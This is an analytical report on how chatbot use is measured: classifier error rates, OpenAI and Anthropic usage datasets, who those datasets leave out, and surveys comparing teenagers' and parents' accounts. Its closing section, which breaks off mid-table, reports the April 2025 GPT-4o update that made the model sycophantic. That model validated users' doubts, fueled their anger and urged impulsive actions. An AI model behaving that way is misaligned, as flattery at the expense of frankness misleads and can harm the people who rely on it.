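Even with a perfect definition, a classifier makes mistakes, and they affect rare uses most. The effect depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other messages that it labels by mistake. If *p* is the true share of messages devoted to a use, then:

**observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate**

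Suppose that 2% of messages seek companionship, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It correctly labels 80% of the 2%, or 1.6% of all messages. It also wrongly labels 2% of the other 98%, or 1.96% of all messages. The observed share is about 3.6%, and more than half of the labeled messages have nothing to do with companionship. The same classifier would distort other shares differently:

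| True share | Observed share | Labeled messages that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 82% |
| 30% | 25.4% | 94% |

This classifier overstates the share of uses that make up less than about 9% of messages and understates the share of more common ones. For very rare uses, the observed share is almost useless for estimating the true one. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Measuring a share that small would require a far more accurate classifier, because a false-positive rate of three in 10,000 could produce the same figure even if there were no true cases.

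Classification errors also affect measured trends. If companionship doubled from 2% to 4% of messages and the error rates stayed the same, the observed share would rise from 3.6% to 5.1%, an increase of only 44%. A higher false-positive rate could also raise the observed share without any change in use.

Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

***p* = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

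In the example, this gives (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), which is 2%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. For the same observed share, a false-positive rate of 1% would imply a true share of 3.2%, and a rate of 3% would imply 0.7%.

Small validation samples can't measure the false-positive rate that precisely. Suppose a provider checks 150 messages that aren't about companionship and finds the classifier mislabeled three. That is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. An observed companionship share of 3.6% could then mean a true share anywhere from zero to about 4%. Measuring a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 messages.

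Readers can correct a provider's figures for classification errors only if the provider publishes how often its classifier misses each label and how often it applies the label wrongly, along with the number of messages checked. Those messages would also have to come from the same product and period as the figures. Anthropic reports that Claude and human raters agreed on 84.3% of labels for the type of emotional conversation in a check of 100 conversations, but this overall rate doesn't show how often Claude missed companionship or saw it where there was none. If companionship made up 2% of conversations, a classifier that never used the companionship label would still agree with human raters about that label 98% of the time. The 100 conversations may also have been unusual, because they came from users who had chosen to share them, for example by reporting a bug.

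Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published enough data to roughly correct the classifier's results. One of them labeled 194 conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier identified 78% of the expressive conversations (its sensitivity), but only 35% of the conversations it labeled expressive actually were (its precision). Multiplying the observed share of expressive conversations by precision and dividing by sensitivity gives an estimate of the true share, so an observed 20% becomes about 9%.

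This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's reading of a small sample. Precision also changes with how common a use is, so the 35% may not apply to other products or to earlier years of the same data. Many of the errors were conversations where someone disclosed something personal while asking for help. The 9% is therefore an estimate of the share of conversations that were mainly expressive, and the share with any emotional content would be higher.

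### What outsiders can check

A common objection to these studies is that nobody outside the company can verify them. Outsiders can't read the conversations, try a different classifier or test a question the company chose not to ask. Providers also have commercial reasons to be careful about what they release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from usage data. A company facing lawsuits or new rules over emotional use would have a reason to prefer definitions that make such use look rare. The published figures aren't necessarily biased, but outsiders have little means of finding out.

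Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released the tables in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* under a license that lets anyone reuse and adapt them. OpenAI has also published the classifier's instructions, so critics can see what a label includes and try the instructions on other conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this with their donated histories and found that practical guidance made up 28.8% of conversations, close to the 29% of messages that OpenAI had reported worldwide. Other topics differed by up to 5.5 percentage points. Because the two datasets covered different people, and one counted conversations while the other counted messages, these comparisons provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's figures are right, though a very large discrepancy would have been a warning sign.

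The tables are much less useful for studying emotional use. The first version of Signals gave only the seven broad topics, so outsiders could not separate relationships from small talk and role-play. It also gave only rankings and shares of messages, not how many people used the chatbot for each purpose.

Anthropic published Clio's instructions too, and outsiders can run a similar system on public or donated conversations. That would test the method, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic's figures for Claude are accurate.

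A provider could allow a much better check without releasing any conversations by letting independent auditors work inside its secure systems. The auditors would label a few thousand randomly chosen messages, plus extra examples of rare uses, and publish only how often the classifier was right and wrong for each label. But someone would have to read those messages. OpenAI's researchers avoided reading users' messages, while Anthropic's staff validated Clio by reading 100 randomly chosen conversations and another 100 that its safety systems had flagged. Asking users for permission would make the check less intrusive, but people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse.

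## What conversation records show, and whose are missing

In September 2026, adults with personal ChatGPT accounts used the chatbot mostly for practical advice, writing and looking things up. About a third of their messages were for work. These figures come from the third version of OpenAI's Signals, which appeared on October 26 and covers a million messages from each month since July 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compared the first and last months:

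| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health and fitness questions, has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five was a request for information, roughly the same share as writing. That leaves about one message in six for self-expression (relationships, small talk and role-play) and messages that fit no other topic combined, so self-expression was a small share of use in 2025.

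Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of work messages sent to ChatGPT more than tripled, but non-work messages grew eightfold, so work's share fell. A regulator who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT less at work.

Some of the changes probably reflect new products rather than new habits. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that multimedia had reached 7.8% of messages after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April. In Brazil and Colombia it was more than 10%. The decline in technical help is harder to interpret, because Signals leaves out Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledged that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A programmer who switches to Codex disappears from the data, even if they use AI more than before.

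The people sending the messages have changed too, so an overseer who still pictures the typical user as a young man writing code is out of date. Rijo reports that accounts with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from those 65 and older tripled to 2.7%.

### Why the new figures don't match the 2025 ones

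Many people still quote older figures from the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that non-work use had risen from 53% to more than 70% of messages in a year. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%.

Non-work use has risen by 19 percentage points, from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in OpenAI's new release. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI also revised the figures for earlier months, including the one for July 2024. Comparing the latest figure with the one from 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest a slight decline.

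One reason for such differences is how OpenAI draws its samples. Its *Download data and methodology* explains that the 2025 study started with a random sample of conversations and took one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples from all messages. In the 2025 study, a conversation with forty messages counted as much as one with two, but in Signals it contributes twenty times as many messages on average.

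The 2025 percentages are therefore closer to shares of conversations, although people usually quote them as shares of messages. For example, if role-play conversations have three times as many messages as average, 0.4% of conversations would be 1.2% of messages.

The labels can also mislead. The 4.2% in 2025 covered only programming, while the 4.6% in September 2026 covers all technical help, including mathematics and data analysis. Comparing them would suggest that programming had grown slightly, when technical help has fallen by about two-thirds since mid-2024. United Nations University cites the 4.2% to dispel the myth that everyone uses AI to code. The figure is good evidence about personal ChatGPT accounts, but it doesn't measure how much people code with AI, because many people who do so use other tools.

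The new release gives only the seven broad topics, so it has no newer figures to compare with the 1.9% for relationships and the 0.4% for role-play.

### How much use is emotional

The 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection is a narrow measure of emotional use, partly because similar messages can get different labels. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier give "Im feeling worried" as an example of personal reflection, but "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" as an example of small talk. Questions about the model, such as whether ChatGPT has feelings, count as "other". Someone who chats with ChatGPT for company could send all three in a few minutes, and only the first would count toward the 1.9%.

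OpenAI also classed 11% of use in 2025 as "expressing", its label for messages that contain no request. That is almost six times the share for relationships and personal reflection, but the 11% also includes play and idle conversation.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, the affective category, which also takes in coaching and counseling, made up 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. Companionship and role-play together accounted for less than 0.5%, or fewer than about 22,000 conversations. More than four-fifths of the conversations that Anthropic called affective were therefore about advice, coaching or counseling. A reader who takes the 2.9% as a measure of companionship will overestimate companionship roughly sixfold or more, while one who takes the 0.5% as a measure of all emotional use will make the opposite mistake. (Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance used a broader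 definition and arrived at 6%.)

The percentages also depend on what else people do with a chatbot. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's conversations are about programming and 2.9% are emotional. If all the programming conversations moved to a separate coding product, the emotional share would rise to 4.8%, even if nobody changed how they seek support. So a difference between the emotional shares for Claude and ChatGPT is weak evidence of which one people find more comforting.

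In a 2025 study, OpenAI and M.I.T. researchers used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, but this doesn't show that emotional use is limited to those users.

Consider a chatbot with 1,000 users who send 100,000 messages in a month. Ten of them send 200 emotional messages each, and another 300 send two each:

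| Users | Emotional messages each | Emotional messages in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 690 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2.6% of all messages were emotional, and ten people sent 77% of those. Yet 31% of users sent at least one emotional message that month. A developer who looked only at who sent most of the emotional messages would design protections for those ten people and might never test how the chatbot answers the other 300 who sent them.

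### What donated and shared conversations add

Records collected outside the companies generally contain more emotional use than the companies' own. Karnam and colleagues analyzed about 138,000 conversations from their 300 participants. Health made up 10.1% of topics, about twice the share that OpenAI reported for healthcare messages worldwide. Mental-health conversations and companion use grew over time.

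The participants were heavy users, with an average of about 460 conversations each, compared with 162 for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors. This alone would make almost any use look more widespread, because people who have more conversations have more chances to try things. Suppose that every conversation has a 1% chance of being about companionship, regardless of who starts it. The share of users with at least one such conversation would then be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of conversations each user has had:

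| Conversations per user | Users with at least one about companionship |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 60 | 45% |
| 460 | 99% |

People also seem to find more uses for chatbots as they gain experience. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

Donated histories can show how the same people's use changes over time, but the study included only people who had kept using ChatGPT for a long time. People who confided in it for a month and then stopped are missing. Companion use may therefore have increased more among the participants than among everyone who ever tried ChatGPT.

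The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links and found that about 10% were emotional. This figure is weak evidence of how common emotional conversations are overall, because people choose which conversations to share, and their choices could distort the result in either direction. They might be reluctant to share a conversation about their marriage but eager to share one that moved them, and few would share a routine request to convert ounces to grams.

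WildChat is even less suitable for studying companionship. Nearly all of its users had only one conversation, so anyone who returned to a chatbot every night for company would be hard to find there.

Forum posts are even more misleading. A 2025 Harvard Business Review article, based on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. People are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. The article may show which uses people most like to discuss, but it didn't measure how often they occur.

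The main figures for emotional use differ more than sevenfold:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | One message per conversation | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations | Interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play | 2.9% |
| Shared ChatGPT links | Conversations | Emotional conversations | About 10% |
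| Donated ChatGPT histories | Turns | Treating ChatGPT as a companion, including much role-play | 14.2% |

All of these figures could be reasonably accurate. The providers' figures are the better guide to a typical conversation because they cover a far wider range of users. The donated histories are more informative about committed users, who are most likely to be affected by a chatbot's behavior over months. None of the figures measures the share of all chatbot users who ever seek emotional support.

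### Whose conversations are missing

The providers' samples are huge, but their size doesn't make up for the people they leave out. OpenAI's Signals excludes users who give an age under 18 and those who have opted out of letting the company train models on their messages. It also excludes deleted conversations, conversations from deactivated or banned accounts, business accounts, and OpenAI's education products.

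Logged-out users are also missing. The 2025 study sampled only logged-in users, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The same must be true of Signals, because it includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, and logged-out use isn't tied to an account.

| Missing from Signals | What the figures probably understate |
|---|---|
| People who give an age under 18 | Uses more common among children than adults |
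| People who aren't logged in | Occasional use |
| People who opted out of training | Private or sensitive use |
| Deleted conversations | Embarrassing or regretted use |
| Banned accounts | Use that breaks the rules |
| Business and education accounts, and Codex | Work, study and programming |
| Companion apps | Companionship and role-play |

Some of these gaps are easy to allow for. OpenAI warns on the Signals data page that the data miss most use paid for by employers, so anyone who cites Signals on work can take this into account. Even among personal accounts, use differs greatly by subscription plan. Rijo reports that about three-quarters of messages on the free plan were unrelated to work in September 2026, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan.

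The effect of deletions is harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows what people delete. If 5% of conversations were emotional, and people deleted 30% of those but only 5% of the rest, the emotional share of what remained would be 3.7%. The same applies to opting out of training, if people do so to discuss private matters. But some may opt out to protect their employer's secrets, which would make the data understate work instead.

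Excluding banned accounts from usage data can hide misuse. If a provider bans people for trying to get instructions for a weapon and then removes their conversations, the data will make such requests look rarer than they were. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but it would be a mistake to cite that study as evidence that few people attempt anything dangerous.

Very rare uses can also be missing from the tables for privacy reasons. OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages, according to Rijo. In a sample of a million messages, that cutoff is 0.01%, the same share that OpenAI estimated in 2025 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if Signals had a label for such messages, their worldwide count would be close to the cutoff, and the figure for any single country would almost certainly be withheld.

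Companion apps are outside these datasets because other companies run them. If people who want an AI girlfriend mostly go to an app that sells one, companionship will be rare on ChatGPT and Claude even if it is popular overall. A legislator who wants to know how many people have a chatbot companion would need figures from both kinds of product, without double-counting people who use both.

### The children whom age rules concern

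The largest public datasets on ChatGPT deliberately exclude minors, the group that age rules are meant to protect. Anthropic's data can't fill this gap, because the company doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.

Some children are nonetheless in the data. OpenAI relies on the age people give, so the data leaves out children who gave their real age but includes a 15-year-old who entered a false birth year as an adult. The published tables don't show how many of the messages attributed to people aged 18 to 24 came from younger users.

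Young adults' heavy use of ChatGPT gives some reason to think that teenagers use it a lot too. In the 2025 study, which excluded minors, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages. Harvard Gazette (2025) mistakenly described this as nearly half of all 2.6 billion daily messages on the platform. If minors sent a tenth of all messages, people aged 18 to 25 would have sent about 41%. The age pattern doesn't show what teenagers use ChatGPT for. A 16-year-old has more homework than a 24-year-old, no job to write emails for, and quite possibly different reasons for wanting company.

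Adding children to the data might hardly change the overall figures. Suppose that children send 8% of messages, that 6% of their messages seek companionship, and that the figure for adults is 2%. The overall share would be:

**0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 6% = 2.3%**

Leaving children out barely affects a provider's results, but a legislator who applied the adults' 2% to children would underestimate their companionship use by a factor of three. For a use that is more common among adults, the same method would overestimate children's use. Without separate figures for children, nobody can tell whether an adult figure is too high or too low for them.

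In its report introducing Signals, OpenAI (2026) lists the exclusion of declared minors among its privacy protections. The automated labeling and random noise that protect adults' messages would work just as well for a table of topics for users aged 13 to 17, though there are good reasons to be careful with children's conversations, and many parents would object to any analysis of them. The stronger argument for excluding minors may be that OpenAI presents Signals to policymakers mainly as a guide to jobs, training and economic policy, for which children matter less.

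Parental-control software is another possible source of records. Some products record which apps a child opens, and some also analyze what the child types. These records can cover several chatbots and companion apps at once, and the child's age usually comes from a parent rather than the child.

They also have serious weaknesses. Parents who pay to monitor their children may be more worried than other parents, sometimes with good reason. Children who know about the software may have their most private conversations on a friend's phone. The company sells to anxious parents, so alarming findings are good advertising, and it can produce them without falsifying anything by choosing the denominator. Suppose that 10% of monitored children use a companion app and 40% of those use it for romantic role-play. The company could report that 40% of children on companion apps engage in romantic role-play,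 and many readers would remember only the 40%, even though the share of all monitored children is 4%.

Such figures are still useful as long as the company publishes how many children it monitored, which apps it covered, how it labeled messages and what each percentage is a percentage of. Its commercial interests are opposed to those of a chatbot developer, which benefits when companionship looks rare, so if both reported similar figures for the same age group using the same definition, their agreement would be more convincing than either figure alone.

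Independent researchers could ask teenagers to donate their chat histories, as adults did for Karnam and colleagues, but they would normally need consent from both the teenager and a parent. A teenager who has been confiding in a chatbot about problems at home is unlikely to ask a parent for consent.

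## What parents believe about children's use

In the autumn of 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each.

Much of the gap comes from parents' uncertainty. Only 18% of parents told Pew that their teenager didn't use chatbots, while 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. Of the parents who answered yes or no, 74% said yes, compared with 64% of the teenagers themselves, so these parents don't seem to assume that their children avoid chatbots. BusinessGhana's title, *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't*, is therefore misleading, since more than a quarter of parents said they didn't know.

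Forty-two percent of the parents said they never talked with their teenager about chatbots. These conversations were least common in households earning under $30,000 a year. Parents in those households were also less likely to say that their teenager used chatbots (42%, against 54% of parents earning $75,000 or more). Yet 20% of teenagers in the poorest households said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in the richest. This is only a hint that parents in poorer families know less about heavy use, because using a chatbot at all is different from relying on one for schoolwork.

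The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) found a similar gap with a narrower question. In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 and 2,000 parents, half of them in the United States and half in Australia. Among the children, 38% said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had. Ipsos did not weight the answers to match the population, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's.

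Parents also reported less of almost everything else their children did online. 54% of children said they scrolled through social media and 38% said they posted on it, while 46% and 30% of parents said their children did. The 11-point gap for AI is not much larger than these 8-point gaps, so part of it probably reflects how little parents see of what their children do on screens. FOSI found a gap even for schoolwork, which parents generally approve of, so children can't be hiding everything their parents miss.

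### How often a parent is right

These totals can't show how many parents are right about their own child, because a parent who wrongly says yes cancels out one who wrongly says no. All the cases below would produce the same Pew results. Each column describes 100 parent-teenager pairs, and "unsure" includes parents who had never heard of chatbots.

| Parent's answer and teenager's use | Every yes or no is right | Answers are unrelated to use | As many as possible are wrong |
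|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the teenager uses chatbots | 51 | 33 | 15 |
| Yes, but the teenager doesn't | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| No, but the teenager does | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| No, and the teenager doesn't | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Unsure, and the teenager does | 13 | 20 | 31 |
| Unsure, and the teenager doesn't | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| **Parents who are wrong** | **0** | **29** | **54** |

The last column is implausible, because parents would have to do worse than random guessing. The truth is probably between the first two columns, which puts the share of parents who are wrong anywhere from 0% to 29%. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers in pairs, so it could settle the question by publishing how each parent's answer compared with their own teenager's. FOSI could do the same if its 2026 survey matched children with their own parents, as the survey in its *Connected and Protected* (2025) did.

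*AI's parent-teen knowledge gap* (Axios, 2024) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which, among parents whose teenagers used generative AI, 37% thought their child had used it and 40% weren't sure. At most 23%, then, wrongly believed their child hadn't used it. The survey took place when these tools were newer, so parents may know more now. The figures also leave out parents who wrongly believed their child used AI.

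### What parents think children use AI for

Parents overestimate some of children's uses of AI and underestimate others. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media surveyed 1,100 Americans aged 12 to 17 and, separately, 1,244 parents in November 2025. *Here are 3 big ways that parents and youth differ on AI* reports that 23% of the parents in that survey named companionship as a use, compared with 8% of the children. Fewer parents than children named searching for information (42% against 59%) and brainstorming (21% against 35%).

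Common Sense Media asked the same questions in its four-country European survey:

| Use of AI | Parents | Teenagers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 59% | 48% | +11 |
| Images or videos | 47% | 27% | +20 |
| Searching for information | 39% | 56% | −17 |
| Personal advice | 33% | 18% | +15 |
| Companionship | 20% | 5% | +15 |

The differences for companionship and information are 15 and 17 points, the same as in the United States. They are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though a flaw in the questions could have produced the same differences twice.

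In the European report, Della Volpe and colleagues conclude that teenagers use AI more than parents think, but the figures they cite don't show this. They compare the 38% of teenagers who use AI every day or most days with the 23% of parents who use it that often themselves. This shows that teenagers use AI more than parents do, which parents could already know. Common Sense Media (2026) similarly announced its American results by saying that children use AI more than their parents realize, but the gap it described was also between children's use and parents' own.

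The other problem is that the text of the European report contradicts the table above on schoolwork. The text says that parents underestimate how often teenagers use AI for practical tasks such as finding information and completing schoolwork, but the table shows that parents overestimate its use for schoolwork. The parents' 59% comes from Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)*, which takes its figures from the report and describes the parents' figure as an overestimate. If those figures are right, the report's text is wrong about schoolwork.

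More parents named schoolwork, a highly practical use, than any other use in the table. Both parents and teenagers named companionship least often. These answers weaken the report's main interpretation, that parents imagine emotional and creative uses while teenagers treat AI as a practical tool. The only practical use in the table that parents clearly missed was looking things up.

The questions probably account for some of the overestimates. The report's chart describes the parents' answers as what they think "kids and teens" use AI for, so a parent who knows that a few teenagers have chatbot friends could truthfully name companionship. Of the five uses in the table, parents named about 2.0 on average and teenagers about 1.5, which is what one would expect if parents were thinking of many children and teenagers only of their own use.

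That explanation doesn't account for the gap on getting information. Parents named more uses overall than teenagers did, but they named this one much less often. It is therefore the survey's most convincing example of parents misjudging what their children do, although it has attracted less attention than companionship. Parents who assume that AI is for essays and pictures may not think to ask whether their child believes what it says about history or medicine.

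### Why figures for emotional use run from 5% to 72%

Whether parents overestimate children's emotional use of chatbots depends on which survey of children is used for comparison. The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report, which found that 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an "AI companion" at least once. Two other surveys give intermediate figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, and FOSI's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025) covers 1,000 Americans aged 15 to 18 who use generative AI.

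| Survey | Who is in the percentage | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four EU countries, April 2026 | Ages 12–17 | Uses AI for companionship | 5% |
| Common Sense Media, US, November 2025 | Ages 12–17 | Uses AI primarily for companionship | 8% |
| Pew, US, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew, US, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
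| Common Sense Media census, US, March 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Ever uses AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| FOSI, US, 2025 | Generative AI users aged 15–18 | Has talked about feelings with a chatbot | 42% |
| Common Sense Media, US, spring 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has ever used an "AI companion" | 72% |

The 72% is the least useful of these for judging how many teenagers seek company from AI. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The definition covered general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, so a teenager who had only ever asked ChatGPT about algebra might reasonably have said yes.

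Michael Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media and one of the report's authors, had doubts about the 72% figure too. He told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, although he thought a lot of children probably did use companions. Other surveys give more reason for doubt. A few months later, only 64% of teenagers told Pew that they used any chatbot. In the 2026 census, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used one. The 72% therefore looks much more like the share of teenagers who had tried any chatbot than the share who had tried a companion.

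The figure also includes people who tried an AI companion once. According to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, about 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily. Even the daily figure may include ordinary use of ChatGPT.

Pew's 12% and the census's 37% differ partly because they use different denominators. Pew's figure is a share of all teenagers, and among those who used chatbots it was 18%. The census's figure is a share of the 86% of children who use AI, so about 32% of all children had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

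That is still more than twice Pew's figure, even though the census includes children as young as 9, who were less likely than older children to discuss their feelings with AI. Among AI users aged 16 and 17, the share was 48%.

The wording probably explains much of the remaining difference between the surveys. Someone who asks whether a friend's text message sounded angry is discussing a personal problem, but may not think of it as emotional support. "Emotional support" also suggests that something was wrong, so a teenager may be more reluctant to say yes. Pew asked for a yes or no on whether teenagers had ever done this, while the census asked how often they did it, which makes occasional use easier to admit. Of the census's 37%, 14 percentage points came from children who did so less than once a month. Only 13% of AI users did it at least once a week, including 5% who did it daily.

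A child who has discussed a problem with a chatbot may still prefer to talk to a person. When the census asked whom children would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. However, 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 chose the chatbot, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. The worry that chatbots are replacing people is therefore mistaken for most children, but more reasonable for unhappy ones.

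The 5% and 8% are closest to what most people mean by companionship, though they may leave out children who seek company only occasionally. By that standard, the parents' 20% and 23% look too high. But if those parents were counting any child who ever talks to AI about a personal problem, their figures could be too low. Neither the census nor FOSI's survey of older teenagers includes parents' estimates of how many children talk to AI about personal problems.

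### What children may leave out

All these comparisons treat children's answers as the truth. Children may underreport their use for the same reasons as adults, and also because researchers normally reach them through their parents. For the census, the polling company SSRS emailed parents, who chose the child with the most recent birthday and could hand over the survey right away. A child who has just been handed a parent's phone to answer questions about AI may not want to mention talking to a chatbot about problems at home.

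Parents' disapproval gives children a reason to be careful. In the Pew survey, 58% of parents said they would not be okay with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 18% said they would. It was the only use on Pew's list that a majority opposed. Of 2,067 eligible parents, 449 also did not let Pew contact their teenager, and those teenagers may use chatbots differently from the ones who took part.

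In the Pew survey, Black teenagers were more likely than White teenagers to report getting emotional support or advice from chatbots (21% against 8%), and Black parents were more likely than White parents to accept it (27% against 17%). Teenagers may report this use more honestly when their parents don't disapprove of it. But acceptance could also lead more teenagers to use chatbots this way, or parents could become more accepting because their children already do.

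The census offers more direct evidence that children keep some things from adults. Among children who used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

Underreporting by teenagers could make parents look more wrong about companionship than they are, but it would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. For the true figure in the European survey to be the parents' 20% rather than the teenagers' 5%, three in four teenagers who sought company from AI would have had to leave it out. In the Middlebury study, about 41 of every 100 students whose logs showed AI drafting text failed to report it. If European teenagers left out companionship at the same rate, the true figure would be about 8.5%, less than half of the parents' 20%. Loneliness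 may well be harder to admit than having AI draft text, so the true rate of underreporting could be higher. On the other hand, careless answers could inflate a figure as small as 5%.

Even modest underreporting by teenagers could explain why parents appear to overestimate their use of chatbots for schoolwork. Middlebury students failed to report asking for explanations 18% of the time. If European teenagers failed to report schoolwork that often, their 48% would become about 59%, the same as the parents' figure. The match is a coincidence, since the Middlebury students were older and had permission to use AI. But Common Sense Media's *AI in Education* also suggests that teenagers probably underreport using AI for schoolwork, so there is little reason to be confident that European parents overestimate it.

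If children underreport whether they use chatbots, parents seem better informed than they are. For example, if 70% of American teenagers used chatbots, rather than the reported 64%, the gap with parents would grow from 13 points to 19. Similarly, if children underreport using chatbots to search for information, parents have missed even more of that use.

### Where parents get their picture

Della Volpe and colleagues suggest that parents may be picking up a story about AI companionship and AI replacing people, while teenagers build practical habits. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because they offer no evidence about what parents read or watched.

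Common Sense Media helped spread the idea that teenagers commonly use chatbots for companionship. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its press release for the finding that 72% of teenagers had used them, called this "mainstream teen behavior". CBS News reported that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and described them as platforms like Character.AI or Replika. A parent who heard this could reasonably have concluded that most teenagers had tried an artificial friend. Four months after the release, Common Sense Media's American survey found that parents overestimated how much children used chatbots for companionship.

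The parents' other errors also fit this explanation. Parents named schoolwork, images and companionship more often than teenagers did, and the news covers cheating, fake images and chatbot romances far more than it covers teenagers looking up facts.

But parents can't have taken the coverage entirely at face value. If they had believed that 72% of teenagers used AI for company, presumably far more than a fifth of them would have named companionship as a use. Parents may also be going by what they see at home, since a child is more likely to show them a funny picture than a routine search. And parents who rarely use AI themselves may not realize how often others look things up with it. When the census asked children what people their age know about AI that adults may not, 21% mentioned schoolwork, but no more than 2% mentioned companionship, emotional support or personal advice. One who mentioned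 advice wrote, "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever."

Researchers could test whether news coverage explains parents' beliefs by asking some parents about their own child and others about children in general. Parents can observe their own child somewhat, but they rely much more on the news to know what other children do. If coverage is responsible, parents should name companionship far more often when asked about children in general. Existing surveys hint at such a difference, since parents underestimated chatbot use when Pew asked about their own teenager and overestimated companionship when Common Sense Media asked about children in general. But because one survey measured use and the other companionship, they can't show whether the difference comes from the topic or from whose children parents were asked about.

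## What developers expected, and the product rules that followed

Unlike parents, developers have records of people's conversations with chatbots. Even with these records, OpenAI twice misjudged in 2025 how people used ChatGPT for advice and company. In April it released a version that flattered people, without having tested for flattery, and in August it withdrew a model that some users thought of as a friend.

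### How a flattering model passed review

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of being frank with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The New York Times reported that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

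The update had gone through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | Why the update got through |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Scores were generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert checks | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the scores and user ratings |
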